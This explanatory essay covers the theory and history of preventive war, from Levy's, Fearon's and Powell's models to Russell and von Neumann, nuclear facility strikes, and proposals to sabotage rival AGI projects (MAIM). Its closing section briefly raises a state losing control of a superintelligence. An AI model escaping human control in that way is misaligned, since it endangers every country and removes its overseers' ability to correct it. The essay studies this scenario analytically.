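# Preventive war and attacks on rival AGI projects

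## What is preventive war, and when does it tempt a state?

A preventive war is one that a state fights now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Historians have found this reasoning in wars across nearly three thousand years. Early in the nuclear age, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the West to threaten or attack the Soviet Union. The same reasoning now appears in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. A state that expects a rival to build AGI first might prefer to attack the rival's projects.

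The political scientist Jack S. Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to head off an unfavourable shift in power between two states. The declining state expects to lose relative power, and the rising state expects to gain it. A state can be declining even while its army and economy grow, if its rival's grow faster. The declining state's leaders expect their bargaining position to weaken and the rival's demands to increase, and they fear that a later war would go worse for them than one today. These concerns about the future matter more than whatever the two states are currently quarrelling about.

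### Prevention and preemption

Preventive war differs from preemption, though everyday speech often treats "preventive" and "preemptive" as the same word. A state preempts when an enemy attack seems imminent and it wants the advantage of striking first. A state that wages preventive war may face no attack at all. Its leaders strike to keep a forecast from coming true, often one about events several years away. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, counts Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 as preemptive and its later strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive.

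Preemptive and preventive attackers also differ in whether they want a war. Preemptors would usually rather avoid one but think they have no choice. Preventers do want one, in the sense that they would demand enormous concessions to call it off and offer few of their own. But they do not always want to fire the first shot. In 1914, German leaders who hoped to block the growth of Russian power insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was concerned about Britain's reaction and about the Social Democrats at home, who he believed would vote money only for a defensive war. Who moves first is therefore weak evidence of motive, and historians have to look at what the leaders on each side wanted.

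Preventive war becomes harder to distinguish from preemption as a declining state runs out of time to rearm or find allies, because its position comes to resemble a preemptor's. The distinction also matters in law, since preemption may be lawful and prevention usually is not. The Nuremberg tribunal accepted preventive action on foreign territory only in a case of "instant and overwhelming necessity for self-defense".

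### Why Levy speaks of a motive

Levy prefers to treat prevention as a strategy, or as one motive among the causes of a war, rather than as a type of war. The term "preventive war" combines a cause with its effect, and because most wars have several causes, it is unclear how strong the preventive motive must be before the whole war deserves the name. The name would fit if the motive were sufficient by itself to cause the war, but Levy can think of no such case. If the motive was only necessary, other conditions may have been necessary too, as he thinks they were when Israel attacked Egypt in the Sinai in 1956.

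*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's verdict that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Taylor and Levy can both be right only if Taylor meant that the preventive motive was present and important in each war, which is a much weaker claim than saying that fear of decline alone caused them all.

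Levy's definition also covers only one kind of response to decline, the open use of military force against a military threat. It excludes covert action, rearmament, alliances and economic reform, which a state can use to try to hold off its decline.

Other scholars define preventive war more broadly. Renshon (2006), in *Why leaders choose war*, includes any action fought to forestall a grave threat to national security, and counts a loss of status or prestige as such a threat. Renshon looks to individual leaders for the explanation, in cases from the Suez crisis of 1956 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The historian Paul Schroeder accepts the reasoning of "better now than later" but argues that some states have gone to war because they feared the international order was breaking down, and that they aimed more to restore it than to destroy an opponent's strength. Levy objects that these definitions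 group together too many different things and make it harder to identify causes. The narrow definition is more useful for asking whether a shift in power will lead to an attack, because the broader ones would count wars in which no such shift took place.

### Why the two states cannot simply make a deal

Fear of decline alone does not explain why a state goes to war. War harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and the rising state has every reason to offer one while it is still weak. Fearon complains that the usual arguments for preventive war skip this point. His own explanation is a commitment problem, in which the bargain fails because the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its later strength.

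In a simple model, two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently settle who owns it. The declining state would win with probability p if it fought now, but with a lower probability p′ if it fought next year or later. War reduces its payoff by c a year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of future benefits. If δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and a benefit of 1 every year for ever is worth 10.

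Fighting now is then worth

(p − c) / (1 − δ).

Under peace, the most that the rising state can hand over this year is the whole good, worth 1. From next year it is strong, and it will concede only enough to make the declining state no worse off than if it fought then. That is p′ − c a year. So peace is worth at most

1 + δ(p′ − c) / (1 − δ).

Setting the two against each other, fighting now pays when

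p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

This is Fearon's condition, with his one-off cost of war spread over the years.

If p = 0.8, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, war now is worth 0.6 a year forever, or 6 after discounting. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, it can expect 1 this year and only 0.1 a year afterwards by waiting. That is worth 1.9 after discounting, so it fights now. If its chance will fall only to 0.78, peace can be worth as much as 6.22, and the two states can avoid war.

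Now suppose the rising state could make a binding promise to give the declining state 0.7 a year forever, whatever happens to the balance of power. This is worth 7 to the declining state, which expects only 6 from war. If the rising state would also lose 0.2 a year by fighting, a war now is worth nothing to it (a 0.2 chance of winning, minus that loss), so it would rather keep the remaining 0.3. Both sides therefore want this bargain even when p′ is 0.3. But next year the rising state's own chance of winning will be 0.7. A war would then be worth 0.5 a year to it, more than the 0.3 it gets under the bargain, so it could threaten to fight unless it got better terms. No court or police force could hold it to the original terms, and the declining state can foresee all this.

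Neither state in this account has misjudged the odds or is especially greedy or malicious. Fearon also argues, against the common view, that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the rival to attack. His example is again 1914. A stronger Russia might never have invaded Austria-Hungary, but it would have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders feared what that would do to the empire's stability. A Russian promise to hold back would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

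Fearon's argument shows that a declining state can have reason to attack without expecting a later war. It does not show that most leaders who started preventive wars reasoned this way, and it probably oversimplifies what leaders believe. Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in 1912 that he thought war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Levy quotes similar remarks from other periods and treats the expected probability of a future war as one of the factors that determine how strong the preventive motive is.

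With the numbers above, the model also implies that a fall in the declining state's chances from 0.8 to just under 0.76 is enough for war. If that were generally true, preventive wars would be far more common than they are. The model goes wrong by assuming that the rising state, once strong, dictates the terms and concedes as little as possible. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a stricter condition for war, based on the most the rising state could credibly concede. That state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, but it might give up everything above that. If war costs each side c a year, the declining state could then hope for p′ + c a year instead of p′ − c.

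| Declining state's later chance of winning (p′) | War now | Best peace if the rising state dictates later terms | Best peace if it concedes all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 6 | 6.22 | 9.82 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

On the generous assumption, a fall to 0.5 no longer makes war worthwhile, but a fall to 0.3 still does. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure by fighting. In the example, the good is worth 10 over time and war now is worth 6 to the declining state and 0 to the rising one, so the surplus is 4. By next year, war will be worth 5 to the rising state, or 4.5 after discounting. That shift of 4.5 exceeds the surplus, so no credible concession is large enough to prevent war.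 By this test, the danger comes from shifts that are both large and fast. If the same fall from 0.8 to 0.3 came in ten equal yearly steps, the shift in the first year would be only 0.45, and the rising state could avoid war by making concessions along the way.

Preemption differs from prevention in trigger and timing, but Powell finds that bargaining fails for the same reason in both. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

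A rising state may benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this can sometimes avert a preventive attack. Under the old European practice of "compensation," a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets this practice as a way to avoid such attacks. Such concessions work only when a state can reliably transfer sources of strength to another state or visibly give them up.

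### What it costs to wait

Declining states often do not resort to violence. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from getting nuclear weapons. Levy therefore asks when the preventive motive is strong, and concedes that the literature mostly offers separate hypotheses rather than a theory. Some of these hypotheses concern what a state stands to lose by waiting.

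The larger the expected shift, the more the declining state will have to concede later, and the worse its prospects if it refuses. Speed matters partly for the reason in Powell's model and partly because leaders cannot know how far the rival will rise, so they take the pace of its rise as a clue. A fast rise also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or come to terms. A shift that looks temporary is easier to wait out. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gain in strength to be temporary, and Levy considers this expectation the critical factor in their choice of appeasement.

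Levy uses the term "step-level shifts" for sudden jumps in power that happen when a state crosses a threshold. Getting a nuclear weapon is the clearest example, and it explains why governments have considered or carried out strikes on a rival's nuclear facilities even when the rival would remain the weaker state overall. A railway can also cause such a shift. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because the trans-Siberian line would let Russia send far more force to East Asia. The Czech sale of arms to Egypt in 1955 had a similar effect on Israeli leaders. Standard indices of national power, which are based on the size of armies, economies and populations, largely miss such jumps, so they are poorly suited to testing the theory.

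States also differ in which kind of power they watch. In the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army and Britain about the German air force. Germany in 1914 feared the troops Russia would have in the field by 1917.

Leaders also have more reason to act early if they expect the rival to use its new strength to make war or extort concessions, perhaps because of an old territorial dispute. Finding security some other way weakens the case for attacking. Before the Sinai war, for example, Israel's leaders believed that a second round of fighting with Egypt was inevitable, and they had failed to get the arms they wanted from France or the United States.

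Levy, following the political scientist Dale Copeland, also expects preventive war to be more likely in a system with two leading powers than in one with many. With many powers, a declining state can hope to find allies later, and a war that weakens both sides would leave it exposed to a third power. But the best-known cases, those of 1904, 1914 and 1941, all arose among many powers, and the United States and the Soviet Union went through the whole Cold War without a preventive war against each other. Nuclear weapons had by then made attacking more dangerous, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of powers, but it suggests that the number is far from decisive.

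### What it costs to strike

Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". A state that attacks is certain to suffer immediately the kind of harm it would only risk by waiting.

A state's motive for preventive war grows as its chance of winning now rises and its expected losses fall, but only up to a point. A state with an enormous lead over a small but growing opponent faces no immediate threat and can wait. A state that is already weaker has little prospect of winning, so weak states rarely attack stronger rivals that are still pulling ahead.

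Before a limited strike meant to keep a rival below some threshold, leaders have to estimate how likely and how painful retaliation would be, whether the strike would set the rival back, and how soon the rival could rebuild. The model above leaves out rebuilding, because in it war settles ownership permanently. If the rival can rebuild within a few years, the attacker has risked full-scale war for a short delay. A strike could also deter other challengers or lead them to arm faster, and Levy notes that nobody had investigated when each of these happens.

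Third parties can change the odds in either direction. German commanders in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia on its own for years to come, but they feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to win a war against Russia and France together.

Leaders also think about the peace that would follow. Britain and France declined to use force in 1936 when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, a region that treaties had demilitarised. Many people have since called this a missed chance. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that the two governments feared that even a successful war would lack legitimacy at home and leave an unstable order. Levy finds this argument promising but wants more evidence from the Rhineland crisis and other cases.

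Domestic politics may restrain democracies in particular. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, and that declining democracies have turned to accommodation, defensive alliances or rearmament. Levy thinks this too strong. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which its advocates justified largely by fears of an Iraqi nuclear weapon, is an obvious difficulty for Schweller's claim. But his argument is about public resistance to wars against strong opponents, and it holds up better for those wars. Elected leaders also have a selfish reason to wait, because a war now could hurt them politically, while their successors would face the consequences of delay.

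Some evidence from psychology counts against this. People tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and they discount future losses less than future gains. Leaders who see only bad options may therefore gamble on a war they would reject if they weighed the risks more calmly. Levy's example is Japan in 1941, the important exception to his rule about weaker states.

Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, describes what Japan's leaders knew as they decided on war. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and British and Dutch support turned the freeze into an economic blockade. Teiichi Suzuki, who headed the board that planned the war economy, expected Japan to collapse within two years under the blockade. Admiral Osami Nagano told the Emperor that the navy had oil for a year and a half of war and that he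 doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised dropping the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with Washington. The army thought that the oil would last and that leaving the alliance might gain nothing. The eventual plan was for a limited war, with no invasion of the United States. Japan would seize the oil and other resources of southeast Asia, fortify a defensive perimeter, and negotiate.

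Japan's decline was real, and its leaders could track it through their shrinking oil reserve. But the blockade was a response to Japanese expansion, and the army refused to withdraw from China, which was the American condition for a settlement. Levy also suggests that the United States may have had a preventive motive of its own, tightening the pressure partly to protect its position against a growing Japan. The shrinking oil reserve largely explains why Japan attacked in December 1941 instead of waiting, but without the war in China, Japan might never have faced that choice.

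## Why did Russell and von Neumann want the Soviet Union confronted, and what does the nuclear record show?

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. General Leslie Groves predicted that the Soviets would have no bomb before 1965, if ever, and Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, notes that many people believed him. Russell told the House of Lords in November 1945 that the Soviets would have one within a few years. Anyone who agreed with Russell expected a step-level shift and had to decide what to do before it happened.

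### What Russell proposed

Russell started writing about the bomb within three days of Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) wanted an international authority with the sole power to make such weapons, but he expected both the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse. His second choice was for America to use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on every country not closely allied with it. If this took one or two wars, "they would be brief, and would soon end in decisive American victory". He thought the American government respected international justice too much to try this.

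Russell's critics have since found three proposals in what he wrote over the next three years: to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, to carry out the threat if it refused, and to attack without an ultimatum. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examines more than a dozen of his public statements and finds that he proposed the threat in many of them but never proposed an attack without an ultimatum. Russell did describe such an attack in a private letter of September 1945. He told his friend Gamel Brenan that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

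Russell made the threat in an October 1945 magazine article called "Humanity's Last Chance". He proposed that the Western powers form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified, and he wrote that a pretext "would not be difficult to find". The war had to be winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government had to be democratic, and the purpose had to be a system in which wars were less likely. In December 1947 he put the ultimatum more bluntly to the Royal Empire Society: "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think that Russia would give in.

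By then Russell wanted the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, with inspections. The Soviets had rejected it. Inspections would have let them make a binding commitment, which a rising state usually cannot do. Russell also preferred threats to patience because he had supported appeasing Hitler on pacifist grounds, had decided that this was a mistake, and now saw Stalin in the same role.

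Underneath was a comparison between two wars. Lackey reconstructs it as a utilitarian argument: a small war that only one side can fight with atomic bombs is less bad than a much larger war in which both sides have them. Suppose a war now would do harm H₁, while a war later would do harm H₂ and has probability q of happening if the West waits. War now does less expected harm when

q > H₁ / H₂.

If the later war would be ten times as destructive, a 10% chance of it is enough to justify war now. The argument therefore holds without certainty about the future, but only if H₁ is small and winning now would remove the later danger for good.

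Military strategists soon told Russell that H₁ would not be small. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) reported their view that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviets from overrunning Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover. The first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach. He expected most educated people there to die in labour camps. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. He did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong.

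This is the harshest thing he is known to have written on the subject, but he does not call for immediate war in it. The strategists believed that in a few years Western Europe would have recovered and rearmed, making the West stronger, and the Soviets would still have no bomb. If they were right, the West's strength on the ground was growing faster than its atomic lead was shrinking, so it would be better to fight later. They were wrong about the bomb, which the Soviets tested less than sixteen months later.

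Russell's speech at Westminster School in London in November 1948 caused the most trouble. In the talk he recommended strengthening the Western alliance until the Russians could see that they would lose a war. When someone then asked about Britain's chances of surviving a war, he answered that there were three possibilities "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before Russia had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. *The Observer* reported this under the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb".

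In his answer he ranked possible wars but did not call for one, and he had the "if" clause italicised when the talk was printed. But he thought an early war might be quick. When a listener asked why, he replied that well-informed people had told him atomic bombs would soon defeat the Russian war effort. Six months earlier he had reported that some experts expected Western Europe to be lost first.

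### The denials and the dispute

Russell wrote to *The Observer* that he had not urged immediate war. In 1951 he admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might persuade the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954.

In a BBC interview in March 1959, John Freeman asked Russell whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell said. He said he had not advocated a nuclear war, but had wanted great pressure put on Russia and had thought it might be necessary to fight if the pressure failed, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Shortly afterwards he claimed that he had completely forgotten these views when he issued the 1953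 denial. That is hard to believe, since the denial referred readers to the 1951 letter in which he had admitted them. Perkins suspects that Russell had in fact forgotten the letter to Marseille and, once it appeared, wanted to draw attention away from its contents.

Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends Russell more fully. It argues that he never advocated preventive war, only a conditional threat meant to avoid war, much as a police officer might mention the death penalty to get a confession without wanting an execution. Blitz attributes the Marseille letter's tone partly to the Berlin blockade, but Russell wrote the letter seven weeks before the full blockade began in late June. Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, replies that he does not much mind whether people call the policy a form of preventive war, as long as they state it correctly.

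In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, Lackey (1996) argues that the condition makes little moral difference. He compares Russell to a killer who resolves to murder the next woman he meets in a polka-dot dress, and who is no less wicked for thinking he is unlikely to meet one. Lackey adds that Stalin would have yielded only to a threat he believed, and would probably have believed it only if the American president had publicly committed to carrying it out. On this view, Russell was proposing either a useless bluff or a commitment to mass killing.

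Perkins and Blitz are right about the texts. An ultimatum gives the other side a way out that a surprise attack does not. Lackey's comparison omits this, because the woman in the polka-dot dress gets no warning. But Lackey is right that the policy has to be judged by its probable consequences, and Russell had almost no evidence about how Stalin would respond. Blitz himself faults Russell for ignoring George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union. Kennan had warned in 1947 that public threats could prevent the Kremlin from backing down even when it wanted to. Russell was prepared to fight if his ultimatum failed in that way, and the war would have been preventive.

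### Von Neumann's remark

Von Neumann's reputation as an advocate of preventive war rests largely on a single quotation. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), his obituary in *Life* magazine, quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and adds that if they said five o'clock, he asked why not one o'clock. Later books repeat the line, and Blitz traces their citations back to this obituary. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of a book by William Poundstone, says *Life* printed the words in 1950, seven years before the obituary appeared.

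Blair wrote the obituary seven years after the date he gives for von Neumann's remark, and he doesn't say who heard it or on what occasion. He had evidently talked to von Neumann's wife and colleagues, and he says separately that von Neumann was one of the few scientists who favoured preventive war. The obituary is therefore fairly good evidence of von Neumann's general view but poor evidence of his exact words. Nothing in it shows that von Neumann ever worked out a plan or proposed one to the government.

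According to Blair, von Neumann's reasons were close to Russell's. He thought that the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, that world government was inevitable, and that it could not come while Soviet communism ruled half the globe. *Can We Survive Technology?* similarly describes a world grown "both undersized and underorganized". Von Neumann differed from Russell in being certain that war would come. Blair quotes him as saying that with the Russians it was a question of when, not whether. That sets q at 1 in the inequality above, so any war now that is less destructive than the later one becomes worth fighting. His certainty also leaves no terms that the Soviets could accept to avoid attack.

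Popular accounts often credit the argument to game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice that von Neumann helped to found. In a scholarly version of this account, *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) argues that von Neumann saw the nuclear confrontation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. In the table, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is the worst, and A's result is listed first.

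| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 2 by attacking and 1 by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both attack and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited.

Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, points out that this does not lead to von Neumann's advice. The players in the table choose without seeing each other's move, so neither can strike first. Even if A could move first and attacked, B would attack in return and both would still get 2. The game gives no reason to prefer one o'clock to five o'clock, and it includes no shift in power over time that would make waiting worse. Zagare also quotes Poundstone, on whom Field relies, as doubting that von Neumann or anyone else thought of the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma around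 1950. Others probably read the game theory into his views later. A belief that war was certain and that the Soviets were getting stronger is enough to explain the remark.

### Why the United States did not strike

For the first few years the United States could not have won the short war that Russell imagined. Lackey gives the size of its stockpile, which stayed secret for decades:

| Year | American atomic bombs |
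|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | no more than 50 |

Delivering the atomic bombs would have been difficult too. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the Strategic Air Command's bombers failed to take off, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the following year, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. The Harmon report, a 1949 military study, concluded that even 100 well-placed bombs would not cripple the Red Army's ability to move west. Lackey therefore thinks an attack in 1948 would have killed great numbers of Russians and then led to a Soviet occupation of Western Europe. He suspects that Russell's ultimatum alone might have led to such an occupation.

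The same problem appears in NSC 68, the policy paper of April 1950 that set out American strategy for the Cold War. NSC 68 estimated that an atomic attack would not by itself make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. It also raised moral and political objections. In the passage Blitz quotes, it expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant and the responsibility for it "morally corrosive". It also expected allies to doubt that the war was just, and a satisfactory international order to be hard to build afterwards.

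In *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg (1988) shows that preventive war had serious supporters inside the American government in the early 1950s, especially in the air force. He also finds that officials in 1950 and 1951 thought the West was too weak for a showdown and wanted to delay one until it had rearmed. Weakness cannot explain American restraint throughout the decade, because by 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons. Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war privately that year, after the balance had improved, but his administration formally rejected it in 1954. Field likewise finds that Truman and Eisenhower both considered the idea seriously, but that neither would approve an unprovoked surprise attack. By 1954 the Soviets had tested a thermonuclear weapon, so both the moral objection and the fear of retaliation weighed against an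 attack, and it is difficult to say which was decisive.

American officials had the same argument about China in 1963 and 1964, this time from a position of overwhelming strength. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) describes how the Kennedy administration explored action against the Chinese nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviets, who were not interested. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The officials who wanted to attack had expected a nuclear China to be far more aggressive than it became.

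### What the absence of nuclear war proves

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war between the superpowers, which refutes the claim that such a war was certain but is much weaker evidence against the claim that it was likely. Blitz notes that when journalists questioned Russell in the early 1950s, he put the chances of war at six to four, or 60%. His estimate gave peace a probability of 40%, while an estimate of 10% for war would have given it 90%, so the peace that followed favours the lower estimate by a little over two to one. This single outcome is not enough to establish whether the world was fairly safe or just lucky.

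We also cannot tell from the later peace what an ultimatum in 1946 would have done. The peace does show that Russell's list at Westminster School was incomplete, because it left out long coexistence between two armed blocs. He had considered that possibility in an April 1948 article, where he ranked a stable division of the world above every kind of war but set it aside as unlikely.

### Strikes on nuclear facilities

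No state has fought a full-scale war to stop a nuclear-armed superpower from emerging, but several have attacked a rival's nuclear facilities. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) compares cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked such facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so when they had recently fought the other country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had sharply different foreign policy interests. The losses an attacker could expect made surprisingly little difference. The perceived threat mattered most, which fits Levy's view that leaders ask how the rival will use its new strength.

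Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 to keep Saddam Hussein from using it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid destroyed the reactor, and for years it was the standard example of a successful preventive strike. Using Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option before the raid, without a proper weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam set up a secret programme based on enriching uranium, which was a slower and more difficult route. It was badly run, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it. The strike kept Iraq from using the reactor but gave it a stronger reason to seek a bomb another way. Nobody knows how fast Iraq would have moved if Israel had left the reactor alone.

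The Syrian case is more favourable to the attacker. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site and did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it rebuilt. The programme seems to have depended on a single unfinished plant and on North Korean help. However, civil war broke out in 2011, so the strike does not fully explain why Syria apparently never rebuilt.

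Iran had much more to rebuild with. In June 2025 Israel attacked its nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists, and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. The stated aim was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Both figures depended on what had survived. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and after the strikes its inspectors could no longer verify where it was. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and suspended cooperation with the agency. The first campaign had not removed the motive for attacking again, and attacks on Iran resumed eight months later, in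 February 2026.

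## Why might a state attack a rival's AGI project?

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Six months later Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja compared such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

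### From superintelligence to sabotage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect the decisive step to come when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, each generation designing the next. They call this an intelligence recursion. The leading countries may be only months apart today, but the first to fully automate AI research could pull far ahead before the others could catch up.

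If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state gains an ability to do military research and engineering that nobody else can match. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about how quickly new ones would arrive, and they think the leader might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. If the state loses control of the superintelligence, every other country is in danger too, including its allies.

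Either outcome threatens other states' survival, and no promise would reassure them. This is Fearon's commitment problem with much higher stakes. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

The last premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. They need enormous amounts of computing hardware, housed in data centres that are hard to hide. Most AI companies also guard their secrets poorly and depend on fragile supply chains for their chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, so the attack shows that data centres are vulnerable but is very little evidence of why a state might attack an AGI project.

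If all these premises hold, a state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has both a strong reason and the means to stop it. In order of severity, it could respond with espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or physical strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, so that each step warns the rival before a harsher one follows. If the rival ignored the warnings and fortified its project, it would reveal its intentions and make harsher measures easier to justify.

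Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the original argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. The argument is also a policy proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will want to sabotage rival projects whether or not anyone approves, and they want states to turn that impulse into a stable system with agreed warnings, regular talks and inspections.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

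The proposed system is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, each nuclear power holds back because the other has a second strike, the ability to destroy an attacker with nuclear weapons even after suffering a nuclear attack. While MAD deters by threatening punishment, MAIM deters mainly by denial, which means making an act unlikely to succeed. A state has less reason to spend heavily on a bid for dominance if its rivals will wreck the project before it is finished.

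Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state must know who attacked it in order to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't require this, since the risk of sabotage may deter a developer that could never identify the saboteur. MAIM also depends on each side's AI projects staying vulnerable to attack, unlike the weapons in MAD, which must be able to survive one. They therefore advise against fortifying projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a system that relies more on verification.

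For preventive war, the most important difference between mutual assured destruction (MAD) and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is when a state must act on its threat. A nuclear power can uphold MAD for decades without firing a weapon. Under MAIM, if a rival continues a forbidden project despite warnings, a state that has not been attacked must either attack or let its threat lapse.

Hendrycks and Khoja call attacking a rival's AGI project "AI preemption", because states would act against projects that they saw as imminent threats. But the imminent threat is a capability, and the rival may have no plan to attack anyone. The attacking state is trying to keep the rival from gaining an unbeatable lead. This is prevention by Levy's definition, at least when the attack is an open military one, since he excludes covert action. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself uses the term "preventive sabotage".

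The word Hendrycks and Khoja chose fits better if one accepts their claim that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, because sabotage would then be self-defence. But declining states have often seen a rival's growth as a threat to their existence, so the same reasoning would make many preventive wars count as defensive.

A state might also attack because it fears that its rival will lose control of the AI. A government that bombed a foreign data centre for this reason would be trying to stop an AI that might kill everyone, including the rival's own people, rather than trying to keep the rival state from growing stronger.

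Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had this danger in mind when he wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) for *Time* magazine. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden computing cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. The ban would apply equally to the United States and China, and the strikes would enforce it rather than protect any country's lead, though people sometimes cite the article as a call to bomb rivals.

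The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes a similar distinction in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. He separates threats that enforce well-defined safety standards from strikes that states launch partly because no such standards exist. The distinction would be less clear to the country under attack. The airstrikes Yudkowsky describes could hit a state that had never signed the agreement, and its leaders might not believe that the attackers cared only about safety.

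### Would arriving first be decisive?

A state's motive for a preventive attack depends on how far it expects power to shift. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon argues that AGI would probably not shift power between nuclear-armed states enough to warrant attacks. His argument also covers superintelligence, which he includes in "AGI".

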